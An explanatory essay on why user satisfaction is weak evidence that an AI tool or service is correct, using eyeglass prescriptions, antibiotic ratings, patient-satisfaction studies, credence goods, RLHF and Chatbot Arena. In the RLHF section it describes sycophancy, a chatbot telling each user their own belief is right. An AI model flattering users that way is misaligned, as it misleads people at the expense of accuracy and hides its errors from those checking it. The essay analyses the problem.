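# Why user satisfaction is weak evidence that an AI tool is correct

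## What satisfaction measures and what correctness requires

User satisfaction, also called approval, is what people report about a tool they have used, such as a star rating, a preference, or a willingness to recommend it or use it again. Correctness is the agreement of the tool's output with the best independent answer available, whatever the user thinks of it. Businesses collect satisfaction data because it is cheap and arrives quickly, and AI developers also train chatbots on it. High satisfaction and correct output often occur together, but users can also be satisfied with incorrect output. This is most likely to go unnoticed when a tool's errors all lean the same way.

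For example, suppose a short-sighted student of twenty needs lenses of −2.00 dioptres (D, the unit of lens power; minus lenses correct short sight), but a machine measures her eyes and she ends up with −2.50. The letters on the chart look crisp, and she leaves the shop delighted. Her lenses are still too strong by two of the 0.25 D steps opticians usually work in. Iwata (2026) explains in *Short-Term Residual Myopic Bias Measured by Open-Field Autorefraction* that the rule is to prescribe the weakest minus lens that gives the best sight. Young eyes can offset the extra power by focusing harder, so the student sees no blur. If she gets headaches later, she may well attribute them to her coursework rather than her lenses.

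Optometrists call this error overminus. Wilkinson warns in *Minus Cylinder Subjective Refraction Techniques for Clinicians* that too much minus power makes the chart look darker, and that patients can mistake darker for better. *Street Smarts*, a column in the trade magazine Optometric Management, describes patients in over-minused glasses as an everyday sight.

Ohlendorf, Leube and Wahl (2020), in *Advancing Digital Workflows for Refractive Error Measurements*, studied something close to the student's case. They measured 100 adults with an automated device and then with a standard refraction by an examiner. The automated readings were on average 0.35 D more negative. Participants then compared three corrections in quick succession: 32% liked the automated one best, 23% the standard one, and 31% a hybrid in which the examiner had adjusted only part of the automated prescription. With 100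 people, chance could easily produce a gap between 32% and 23%. More people also chose the hybrid than the standard correction even though both had the same average power, so extra minus power cannot fully explain the preferences. In a field study of 708 people in rural India, *Quality of eyeglass prescriptions from a low-cost wavefront autorefractor*, the preference was reversed: 42% preferred the examiner's prescription and 33% the automated one when they did not know which was which. The safest reading of the first study is that people showed no sign of rejecting lenses that were, by the usual standard, too strong.

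### What each kind of approval asks of the user

"Satisfaction" covers several different judgements, and they make different demands on the person giving them.

- Ease of use asks people to report their own effort. On that they are the authority.
- Trust asks for a forecast: will the tool be right next time, on a case the user has not seen yet?
- A stated preference asks for a comparison. Someone can prefer one answer to another when both are wrong.
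- Willingness to recommend adds a guess about somebody else, whose eyes or symptoms may be quite different.
- Return visits ask for no opinion, only for behaviour, and the behaviour is ambiguous. People go back to a restaurant because they liked it and back to an optician after a week because something is wrong.

None of these requires the user to check the output against an independent answer. If a user does so anyway, the rating reflects what they found.

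One of these judgements can also stand in for another. *'Ease of adaptation' predicts preferred spectacle prescriptions better than visual acuity* (2024) reports a reanalysis of a trial in which 196 people wore two prescriptions for three weeks each, without knowing which was which. Participants rated how easy each pair was to get used to and said which they preferred. Among the 77 people who found one pair clearly easier to get used to, 94% preferred that pair. Among the 32 who read at least four more letters on the eye chart with one pair, 59% preferred that pair, a result that is hard to distinguish from chance in a group that small.

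The researchers conclude that optometrists should sometimes trade a little sharpness for comfort. That is reasonable for glasses, since people won't wear a pair they can't get used to. But it would have been a mistake to infer from those preferences which pair gave sharper vision. The evidence is limited, though, because the two pairs typically differed by only two letters on the chart, so sharpness had little room to affect which pair people preferred.

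Return visits can undercount problems, though they seem like stronger evidence because the customer has to act. *What are the causes of non‐tolerance to new spectacles* (Beesley, Davey and Elliott, 2022) covers 279 return visits by people who had problems with new glasses, at a group of British practices where such visits followed 2.3% of eye examinations. The count includes only people who noticed a problem, blamed the glasses and made the trip, and the researchers think many unhappy patients probably never come back.

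Staff telephoned 161 of the patients after the practices had remade their glasses, and 146 said they were happy. Two of the researchers, both optometrists, had judged the quality of each repeat examination from the records. They considered the examination unsatisfactory for 44 of the 161 patients, and 29 of those 44 had said they were happy.

All 15 unhappy patients were also among the 44, but this overstates how reliably complaints indicate a fault, because the match is partly built into the scoring. The assessors counted a refund or the need for yet another visit as grounds for calling an examination unsatisfactory, and 12 of the 15 had one or the other. The 29 contented patients are more informative because the scoring method did not require their opinions to differ from the experts'.

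### Correct compared with what?

Judging 29 examinations poor, or a lens 0.35 D too negative, requires something to compare them with, which medical researchers call the reference standard. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition being tested for. It reserves the term "gold standard" for a reference free of error, which few references are.

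For glasses, the usual reference is the standard refraction. An examiner swaps lenses in front of the eye, the patient says which is clearer, and the examiner settles on the most positive (or least negative) power that gives the sharpest sight. The reference therefore depends partly on the patient's opinion, and participants in the study by Ohlendorf and colleagues made 25 such choices on average. Unlike a satisfaction survey, though, the examiner follows a fixed rule for using the answers, which guards against prescribing too much minus power. Repeated refractions still differ, by ±0.27 to ±0.75 D in earlier studies that Ohlendorf and colleagues cite.

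Inconsistency in the reference used to judge a tool is fairly harmless, but errors that the reference shares with the tool do more damage. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots, mostly on X-rays. One commercial platform found 92.3% of the lesions when the reference was what human readers saw on the same images, but only 47.9% when it was a three-dimensional scan read by people who did not know the software's answers. Ordinary X-rays fail to show many lesions, so human readers and the software both miss them and therefore agree.

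In 34 of the 44 studies, the reference was either a reading of the same image or something the reviewers could not determine. Better references also make errors. In a study that checked three-dimensional scans against tissue from cadavers, the scans picked up 89% of lesions. Such a scan is still far more useful than a second look at the same X-ray, because its errors have different causes from the software's. User approval is a weak check in this respect, because users usually base it on little more than the output itself.

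### Random error and directional bias

Errors can be random or systematic. JCGM, the international committee that publishes the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably across repeat measurements, and generally takes its average to be zero. It defines systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. Directional bias extends the idea of systematic error to many cases, where the tool errs in the same direction for one person after another.

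The difference matters because averaging removes only one of them. Write each reading as

reading = true value + *b* + *e*

where *b* is the bias, the same every time, and *e* is the random part, different every time. Averaging *n* readings leaves *b* untouched and shrinks the typical size of the random part by a factor of √*n*. Take a bias of −0.35 D and a random part with a standard deviation (its typical size) of 0.43 D, which is roughly what the German figures imply:

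| Readings averaged | Typical random error left | Bias left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 D | −0.35 D |
| 100 | 0.043 D | −0.35 D |
| 1,000 | 0.014 D | −0.35 D |

After 1,000 readings the random error is negligible, but the average is still 0.35 D too negative. The extra readings only make the wrong answer look more precise. Similarly, a thousand reviews measure precisely how much people like a product, but if the reviewers share a bias toward darker letters, collecting more reviews from them won't remove it.

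A known bias is easy to fix, in this case by adding 0.35 D to every reading. Detecting it is harder, because readings that are all shifted by the same amount look just like readings with no shift. Finding *b* therefore requires a comparison with something outside the tool.

### Mean difference and limits of agreement

The usual way to make that comparison comes from Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. Measure each person with both methods and subtract one result from the other. The average of these differences, the mean difference, estimates the bias. Their standard deviation, *s*, describes the scatter. The limits of agreement are then

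mean difference ± 1.96 × *s*

and if the differences follow a bell curve, 95% of them fall between those limits.

Bland and Altman devised limits of agreement because researchers kept using correlation, which does not detect bias. A machine that reads every eye exactly 0.35 D too negative correlates perfectly with the reference. Correlation can also be high when individual readings differ widely. In their worked example, two meters for measuring how fast a person can breathe out had a correlation of 0.94 across 17 people. The mean difference was only −2.1 litres per minute, but the limits ran from about −80 to +76, too wide for clinical use. In contrast, a comparison of two ways of measuring blood oxygen found a small but consistent bias of 0.42 percentage points, with limits of −2.0 to 2.8, narrow enough for doctors to use the newer method. The acceptable width is a matter of judgement,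 and they advise deciding it before looking at the data.

For the German glasses, the mean difference was 0.35 D, with limits of ±0.84 D around it, so an individual's automated reading could plausibly be anything from 1.19 D more negative than the standard one to 0.49 D less negative. If the differences follow a bell curve, about four in five people got an automated reading that was too negative.

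The researchers hesitate to call this a systematic bias, citing a test that found no effect of the method used. That seems too cautious. The test, a one-way analysis of variance, normally compares the difference between methods with the spread between people. Prescriptions in this sample had a standard deviation of more than 2 D, large enough to hide a shift of 0.35 D. The researchers' person-by-person comparison removes that spread and shows the shift clearly. They also suggest that the machine's infrared light reflects from a different layer of the eye than the one that detects light, which could account for roughly 0.25 D of the shift. The affiliations on the paper include Carl Zeiss Vision, which made the equipment. None of this proves that the standard refraction is right. Bland and Altman point out that when two methods of this kind disagree, neither is unequivocally correct.

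### When approval becomes the training signal

Developers of AI chatbots build approval into the product through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people will rate an answer. Finally, they have the language model produce many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method suits goals that are hard to write down, such as a helpful tone. Lambert describes reward models as proxies for the true objective, and notes that developers now also train on tasks where a program can verify the answer, so approval is only one of the signals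 that shape a modern chatbot. But when developers train on approval, a rater choosing between two answers is in much the same position as an optician's customer choosing between two lenses, and the training will tend to amplify whatever raters lean towards.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. This bias is directional but hard to measure, because it favours the user's view and users disagree with one another. For example, a chatbot might tell people who think an expense is tax-deductible that it is, and people who think it isn't that it isn't. Averaged over all users, its errors may largely cancel out and look random. The pattern appears only when someone sorts the answers by what each user already believed. Yet every user has been told they were right, and so has some reason to be pleased.

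How much a high approval rate should raise anyone's belief that a tool is right depends on how many users would have been just as satisfied with wrong answers. For example, if 95% of an optician's customers are happy, that is weak evidence that their lenses are right if most of them would have been just as happy with the wrong ones.

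## The case for relying on satisfied users

People who trust user ratings assume that right answers please more users than wrong ones do, which is often reasonable. Users have some advantages over outside evaluators, and for many products there is no better test.

### What users are well placed to judge

For some goals, the user's judgement is the standard. If a man asks a chatbot to draft a letter of condolence and finds the result too cold to send, no expert can overrule him. Developers use RLHF for goals like this partly because, as Lambert notes, people often cannot put their own preferences into words. Eyeglass researchers also rely on users' judgement when they ask trial participants which pair they would rather wear. In medicine, Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, treat surveys as a measure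 of how far care centres on the patient, which probably only patients can judge.

Users also know things about their own case that no evaluator does. Someone who asks for a dinner recipe knows what is in the fridge and what the children refuse to eat. A hospital patient knows whether the pain relief came on time, and when several departments share a treatment, the patient may be the only person present at every stage.

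This knowledge has limits, as some of the studies in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (Doyle and colleagues, 2013) illustrate. In two of them, patients' accounts of harmful events in hospital tended to match the medical records. In another, medical reviewers classed only 2% of patient-reported errors as real clinical errors, and reclassified most of the rest as misunderstandings or as behaviour or communication problems. Patients can apparently be reliable about what happened to them and still misjudge whether it was a medical mistake.

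A third argument is that people can often recognise a good result they could not have produced. Someone who can't play the piano can still hear a wrong note. Early work on RLHF depended on this ability. Lambert describes the field's founding question as whether basic preference signals alone could guide a system to solve hard problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated one-legged robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it to do backflips. Nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip or work out how to move the joints. But a backflip suits this method unusually well, because a viewer can see everything that matters in the clip.

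### Many votes and Chatbot Arena

A large group of users may judge correctly even when individual users make mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematics behind this in 1785. If each voter has a 60% chance of picking the better of two answers, and voters make mistakes independently, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. If each voter's chance is only 45%, the majority is right about 16% of the time. The argument therefore works only if voters are at least slightly more likely to pick the better answer than the worse one.

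The best-known attempt to judge chatbots by user preference is Chatbot Arena, a public website that researchers launched in spring 2023 and later renamed LMArena. A visitor types any question and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote them. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024.

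The makers argue that the usual alternative, a fixed exam with known answers, has serious problems. Its questions can leak into the training data, they don't resemble the open-ended way people use chatbots, and for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard or impossible to establish. The makers ask for comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply the same marking scheme.

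To turn the votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a score and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Two chatbots with equal scores each win half the time, and a chatbot whose score is 1 higher wins about 73% of the time. The software finds the scores that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two chatbots that have never been compared directly. It also chooses which chatbots to pair so as to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible. In a simulation based on past votes, estimating the win rates to a given precision took 4,400 votes with this method instead of 6,800.

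All of this measures preference efficiently. To check whether the preferences were sound, Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, and one of two weaker models. Graduate students at Berkeley, acting as experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

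The crowd agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The makers conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They think the experts disagreed mostly over questions with no single right answer, and that the crowd's extra disagreement came mostly from voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

These percentages look better than they are, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles whoever was judging. Against Llama-2-13B, the crowd preferred it 81.2% of the time and the first expert 89.4% of the time. Two judges with those habits would both choose it in 73% of battles and both reject it in 2%, even if their verdicts on individual battles were unrelated. That makes 75% agreement by luck. The same calculation for all four pairings gives:

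| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Judges compared | Actual agreement | Agreement expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 73% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83% | 71% |

So a single vote was weak evidence of which answer a careful expert would have chosen. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the experts had not written the questions and had to guess what the person wanted. But the crowd as a whole picked the same winner as the experts in both match-ups, by a somewhat smaller margin, as one would expect from Condorcet's argument about large groups of unreliable voters. This was an easy test because GPT-4-Turbo was by far the better model, so the result doesn't show that a crowd could rank two closely matched models by accuracy. The makers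 also acknowledge that their voters are probably mostly hobbyists and researchers, and that their study did not cover safety.

The site has since grown to more than 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). The paper mainly criticizes how the leaderboard was run, because a few large companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if every voter judges well. Developers can also train their models on Arena votes, which raises separate problems.

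Researchers still use the votes, and have recently used them to study the voters. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that people's standards have risen. The site suits that question because many of its models are fixed versions, so changes in how people judge them can't come from changes in the models. If standards do rise, an approval score partly measures what else people have tried lately.

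Others have copied the method for more specialised work. *DSArena* (2026) describes arenas for code and for scientific questions, and adds one for data analysis, where the product is a full report. Its designers collect voters' reasons and objective features of each report alongside the votes. This is sensible because a reader can like a report's charts without noticing an error in the analysis behind them.

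### Satisfied patients and good care

Health researchers were arguing about the value of patient satisfaction well before chatbots. Hospitals and insurers collect and publish patient ratings, and sometimes pay doctors according to them, so it matters whether highly rated care is good care.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Doyle and colleagues, who reviewed 55 studies comparing patients' experience with the safety or effectiveness of their care. They counted 429 positive associations, in which better experience went with better care or better health, and 127 cases of no association. Negative associations were rare. The pattern also held for outcomes that did not depend on the patient's opinion, such as survival or blood test results, with 29 positive associations and 11 cases of no association.

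This is real evidence that satisfaction and good outcomes tend to go together, but it has weaknesses. A count gives small and large associations equal weight, and journals may be more willing to publish positive results. The most consistent evidence in the review concerns adherence to treatment rather than correct decisions. In one included analysis, good communication between doctor and patient was associated with better adherence in 125 of 127 studies. If patients who like their doctor are more likely to take their pills, their approval will improve their outcomes whenever the pills are right, even if no one has checked the prescription. Studies that compared patients' ratings directly with the technical quality of care had mixed results, and two that assessed quality from medical records found no association.

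A newer review, *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It found 30 studies of safety in hospitals and other specialist care, none of them randomised trials. Seven showed a consistent positive association between patient experience and safety, six showed none, and 17 were mixed. No study linked worse experience to better safety. The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. Twelve studies looked at "safety culture", which researchers mostly measure by asking hospital staff for their opinion. An association with safety culture shows that patients and staff think well of the same hospitals, which is weaker than showing that those hospitals make fewer mistakes.

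*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known evidence on the other side. It used a national survey of 51,946 American adults, who rated their care overall and answered four questions about how well their doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and made time for them. In the following year, the most satisfied quarter of patients spent 8.8% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. The researchers could track deaths among 36,428 of these people, over an average of 3.9 years, and in that group the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of dying than the least satisfied (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

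Fenton and colleagues suggest that some doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs that do little good and occasionally do harm. Another possible explanation is that sick people see their doctors more, come to depend on and appreciate them, and also die sooner. The researchers adjusted for age, income, chronic disease, self-rated health and earlier use of care. When they left out the sickest patients, the difference in risk of death grew to 44%, whereas it should have shrunk if illness were the explanation. However, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, proposed several methodological reasons why the link between satisfaction and death might be spurious.

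Some of the same researchers studied the question again with a larger sample. Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, followed 92,952 adults for two years, during which 907 died. When they adjusted only for age, income and similar characteristics, satisfaction had no clear link with death. When they also adjusted for health status, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying than the least satisfied. The link appeared only in women, which nobody had predicted.

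The researchers argue that this answers the critics. If satisfied patients had died more often because they were sicker, adjusting for health should have weakened the link between satisfaction and death, but the link appeared only after the adjustment. However, the adjustment relied on patients' reports of their own health, and some people rate everything highly, including their doctor and their health. If a generous rater and a harsh rater both call their health "good", the generous one is probably sicker and so more likely to die, and she is also more likely to be in the satisfied group. Adjusting for reported health could therefore produce a link between satisfaction and death even if doctors had done nothing wrong. Jerant and colleagues also adjusted for prescriptions and hospital stays, which should have removed part of this effect, and the link remained, but a survey of this kind can't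 rule the effect out.

*Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* also provides direct evidence against the idea that doctors get good ratings by providing useless care. It compares groups of patients by how much care of little medical value they received. The groups that received more of it did not give better ratings, and they complained more often that appointments ran late. This comparison is also correlational, and an average over all of a doctor's patients could hide the few who asked for an unnecessary scan and were very pleased to get it.

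The mortality studies are therefore poor evidence that satisfaction is dangerous. They better support the claim that a high rating doesn't guarantee good care, since the most satisfied patients showed no survival advantage under any of the adjustments.

### Antibiotics and five-star ratings

Prescriptions for coughs and colds are a cleaner test because the right answer is often known. Viruses cause most of these infections, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. A Cleveland Clinic team examined 8,437 telemedicine visits for respiratory infections, 66% of which ended with an antibiotic prescription. According to Healthcare Dive, 91% of patients who were prescribed an antibiotic gave the visit top marks, compared with 86% of those prescribed another drug and 72% of those prescribed nothing. But some of the patients who got antibiotics may have needed them, so their satisfaction could have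 been justified.

Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, dealt with this by including only colds and similar infections and bronchitis, in patients with no other diagnosis that might justify an antibiotic. For these, by the researchers' standard, an antibiotic is never the right choice. Among 47,695 rated visits, the results were:

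| What the patient received | Visits | Five-star ratings | One-star ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 7,074 | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| Another drug | 29,654 | 95.6% | 0.4% |
| No prescription | 10,967 | 92.4% | 2.4% |

A five-star rating was slightly more common when the doctor had made the wrong decision about antibiotics. One-star ratings were even more misleading, since 386 of the 396 went to visits in which the doctor had correctly withheld an antibiotic. After adjustment for the length of the visit, the diagnosis and various characteristics of patients and doctors, the odds of a five-star rating were still 2.56 times as high when the doctor prescribed an antibiotic. The doctors had not prescribed antibiotics at random, and patients who pressed for one may have differed in ways the data don't show. But whatever caused the association, the ratings would mislead a manager about the prescriptions.

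The same figures give some support to people who favour satisfaction scores. The doctors had been trained to explain why an antibiotic wouldn't help, they prescribed one in only 15% of visits, and more than nine in ten patients who left with nothing still gave them five stars. Kambam and colleagues question whether such small differences in ratings are meaningful, and for a doctor worried about ratings, they may not be. But if nearly all patients give five stars whether or not they get an antibiotic, the ratings can't help anyone find the doctors who prescribe badly.

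Other studies suggest that patients' satisfaction depends on whether the visit met their hopes and whether the doctor took care with them. In *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of people with coughs in several countries, 95% were satisfied. Going without an antibiotic lowered satisfaction only among those who had hoped for one. *Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care* reviews trials of ways to reduce prescribing. In one trial, 76.3% of patients were very satisfied in the group whose doctors were trying to prescribe less, compared with 63.2% in the other group. Doctors can evidently make good decisions and still satisfy their patients. However, patients may be responding to how well the doctor explains a decision, even if the decision is wrong.

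### When approval is good evidence

The case for relying on satisfied users is strongest when they see the outcome that matters, see it soon, and can compare it with an alternative. Someone who tries walking in two pairs of shoes at a shop meets all three conditions for judging comfort, but none for judging how long the shoes will last.

The telemedicine patients rated their doctors immediately after the visit, before they knew whether they would recover. Asking them a week later would have helped less than it seems, because most of these infections clear up without treatment. A patient who took an antibiotic and got better would probably credit the drug, without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can compare many patients with and without antibiotics, but even they can struggle to tell whether the drug helped. In *Help-seeking and antibiotic prescribing for acute cough*,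 a study in China, patients who received antibiotics recovered in 8.1 days on average and the others in 9.9 days, a difference that could easily be chance. The patients who received antibiotics were still clearly more satisfied.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena always have an alternative answer to compare, which is a real strength of the design. Whether they also see the outcome depends on what they asked for. They know at once whether a joke is funny. They can run a piece of code, though many bugs take longer to show up. With advice about a tax return, they may not find out which answer was better until the tax office contacts them, long after they have voted.

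## The case that satisfaction says little about correctness

Satisfaction is evidence that an output is correct only if users are satisfied more often with correct outputs than with incorrect ones. Sceptics argue that for many tools the difference is small, and that for some, users are satisfied more often with incorrect outputs.

### What one satisfied user adds

Suppose a chatbot gets 70% of tax questions right. Users are satisfied with 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, because a wrong answer about tax usually looks much like a right one. Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and 630 of those satisfy the user, while 300 are wrong and 240 of those satisfy the user. Of the 870 satisfied users, 630, or 72%, got a right answer. Knowing that a user is satisfied therefore raises the estimated chance that the answer is right from 70% to only 72%.

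Bayes' rule gives the same result in a more general form:

odds that the answer is right, once the user is satisfied = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = share satisfied when right / share satisfied when wrong

The odds that an answer is right start at 70 to 30, or 2.33. Right answers satisfy users 90% of the time and wrong answers 80%, so the likelihood ratio for a satisfied user is 0.90/0.80 = 1.125. This raises the odds to 2.63, a probability of 72%. The next table keeps the chatbot's accuracy at 70% and satisfaction with right answers at 90%, and varies only how often wrong answers satisfy users.

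| Satisfied when the answer is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance the answer is right, once the user is satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 69% |
| 90% | 1 | 70% |
| 80% | 1.125 | 72% |
| 45% | 2 | 82% |
| 18% | 5 | 92% |

In the first row, people like wrong answers more than right ones, so their approval is slight evidence against correctness. In all five rows, a company could truthfully advertise that 90% of users who got a right answer were happy with it.

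Complaints can be more informative than praise. In the original example, 10% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones leave the user dissatisfied, so a complaint halves the odds that the answer was right, lowering the probability from 70% to 54%. But complaints can also be misleading, as nearly all the one-star ratings were in the telemedicine visits that Kambam and colleagues studied. The five-star ratings there had a likelihood ratio of 0.97, because 97.7% of the patients who wrongly received an antibiotic gave five stars, compared with 94.7% of those who rightly did not receive one.

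Chatbot users' satisfaction tracked correctness better in an experiment by Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. The researchers had two AI models write a true and a false answer to each of 36 general-knowledge questions. They asked 599 Americans to rate 18 responses each, without telling them which were true. On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction was about 3.8 for true answers and 3.0 for false ones. These averages don't give a likelihood ratio directly, but it would be roughly 1.6 to 2 if individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1 to 1.4 points and a rating of 4 or 5 counts as satisfied. For a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, one satisfied user would then raise the chance that an answer is right to about 80%.

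That is real information, and it counts against the more sweeping versions of the sceptical case, but ratings may rarely be much more informative than this. Participants rated the accuracy of each true or false answer as well as their satisfaction with it, which probably made them think about accuracy more than they otherwise would have. The false answers were also deliberately false, and the researchers kept only those that two other AI models judged clearly different from the truth. Mistakes that a chatbot makes on its own may be harder to notice.

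### What many satisfied users add

People who run a tool usually look at its overall satisfaction rate. With the 90% and 80% figures, that rate is

satisfaction = 0.90 × accuracy + 0.80 × (1 − accuracy) = 0.80 + 0.10 × accuracy

If users are satisfied with 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% lowers satisfaction only from 89% to 86%, even though the tool makes four times as many mistakes. If users are instead satisfied with 95% of wrong answers, the same fall in accuracy raises satisfaction from 90.5% to 92%.

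The figures from Nahar and colleagues imply something similar for a real rating scale. In the group that received only true and false answers, people rated the true ones 0.81 points higher on average. If people rated each answer the same way regardless of the chatbot's other answers, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% would lower average satisfaction by about a quarter of a point out of five.

Collecting more ratings helps only if someone knows exactly how satisfied users are with right and wrong answers (90% and 80% here) and those rates never change. Even then, a thousand ratings leave the estimate of accuracy uncertain by about ten points, because they measure satisfaction to within about one percentage point and each point of satisfaction corresponds to ten points of accuracy. It takes 100,000 ratings to reduce that uncertainty to about one point. If users become three points harder to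 please, satisfaction falls as much as it would if accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, and no number of ratings can distinguish the two. Learning the satisfaction rates for right and wrong answers requires checking a sample of answers against a reference standard, which measures accuracy directly and leaves little need for the ratings.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the quality of an AI's explanations rather than its answers. The researchers showed 200 people a series of wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. A highlight on each line was meant to show which part had determined the AI's choice. For some participants, the highlight covered exactly the right stretch, while for others only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants tried to predict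 the AI's choice in 20 more.

People with fully correct highlights predicted 69% of the choices, and people with the worst ones predicted 52.5%, barely better than guessing. The share who agreed that they understood how the AI worked fell from 59% to 37%. Nearly all of the advantage over guessing disappeared, but claims of understanding fell by only about a third. These people had also just been told 20 times whether their guesses were right, which is more feedback than most users of a tax chatbot ever get.

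Evidence from the field is harder to interpret. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) reports that automatic quality scores for the AI-written summaries that search engines place above their results correlate only weakly with user satisfaction. Users may not notice quality, or the scores may not measure it well. The researchers blame the scores, which makes sense because they aim to predict satisfaction. But a developer who adjusts a quality measure until it matches satisfaction can no longer use it to check whether satisfied users are right.

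### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists studied this problem long before chatbots existed. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished goods that buyers can judge by inspecting them from goods they can judge only by using them, which he called experience goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of the first kind and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a third kind, credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them.

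Repairs are the standard example. Customers can see whether the problem is still there, but once it is gone they can't tell the right repair from an excessive one. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a car that needs a small engine adjustment. If the mechanic does nothing, the owner will find out when the car breaks down again. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine, the car runs well and the owner can't tell that the work was unnecessary.

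*Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* makes the same point about brake shoes replaced too early, which work as well as ones replaced on time, and about a patient who recovers after a healthy appendix is removed. It also gives an example of misplaced blame, in which a wisdom tooth that was sound at a check-up starts to hurt soon afterwards. The toothache doesn't prove that the dentist missed anything.

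Customers can punish bad quality in experience goods by going elsewhere. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) analyses how the threat of losing repeat business keeps sellers to their promises, even about qualities that are hard to specify in a contract, such as the taste of a hamburger. But this threat protects customers only from faults they notice. For example, if a garage replaces a driver's brakes needlessly and the new ones work well, the driver has every reason to return.

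Some figures suggest that this affects what people buy. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations. Unnecessary treatment may not explain the whole gap, since doctors may be healthier than average or more reluctant to have surgery. But a gap is what we would expect if doctors can judge whether they need an operation and most patients can't.

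Economists mostly study credence goods because sellers can exploit the buyer's ignorance, and *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) extends this work to experiments with generative AI. But even when nobody cheats, an AI tool whose users can't see its mistakes will receive the same undeserved approval as a dishonest mechanic. The same chatbot can provide both experience goods and credence goods. A bedtime story is an experience good, since a parent soon finds out whether the child liked it, while advice on whether to declare some income is closer to a credence good.

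### Why errors go unnoticed

Users often find out whether an answer was correct too late to affect their rating, or never find out. A person who overpays tax on a chatbot's advice may never learn of the mistake, because the tax office has no reason to object.

Automated measures of satisfaction have the same weakness. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) presents a method for inferring whether programmers are satisfied with an AI assistant from what they type next. The method counts an answer as satisfactory if the programmer moves smoothly on to the next step, such as asking for comments on the code the AI has just written, and as unsatisfactory if the code immediately causes a new error. This is a sensible way to measure satisfaction, but if a bug surfaces a month later, the method will already have counted the answer as satisfactory.

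Many users, unlike visitors to Chatbot Arena, have no second answer to compare with the first. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat assistants, finds similar satisfaction across products and warns of survivorship bias, since dissatisfied users are more likely to have left. Those who left probably include many who noticed mistakes, so the remaining users' approval is even less informative.

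People complain about some errors much more than others, so correcting every error they report can turn random error into bias in one direction. Suppose a supermarket's tills contain 200 wrong prices, 100 too high and 100 too low. Shoppers report 40 of the high ones and only 2 of the low ones, and the manager corrects every price they report. That leaves 60 prices too high and 98 too low. The tills are more accurate than before, but their errors, which used to balance out, now favour the customers.

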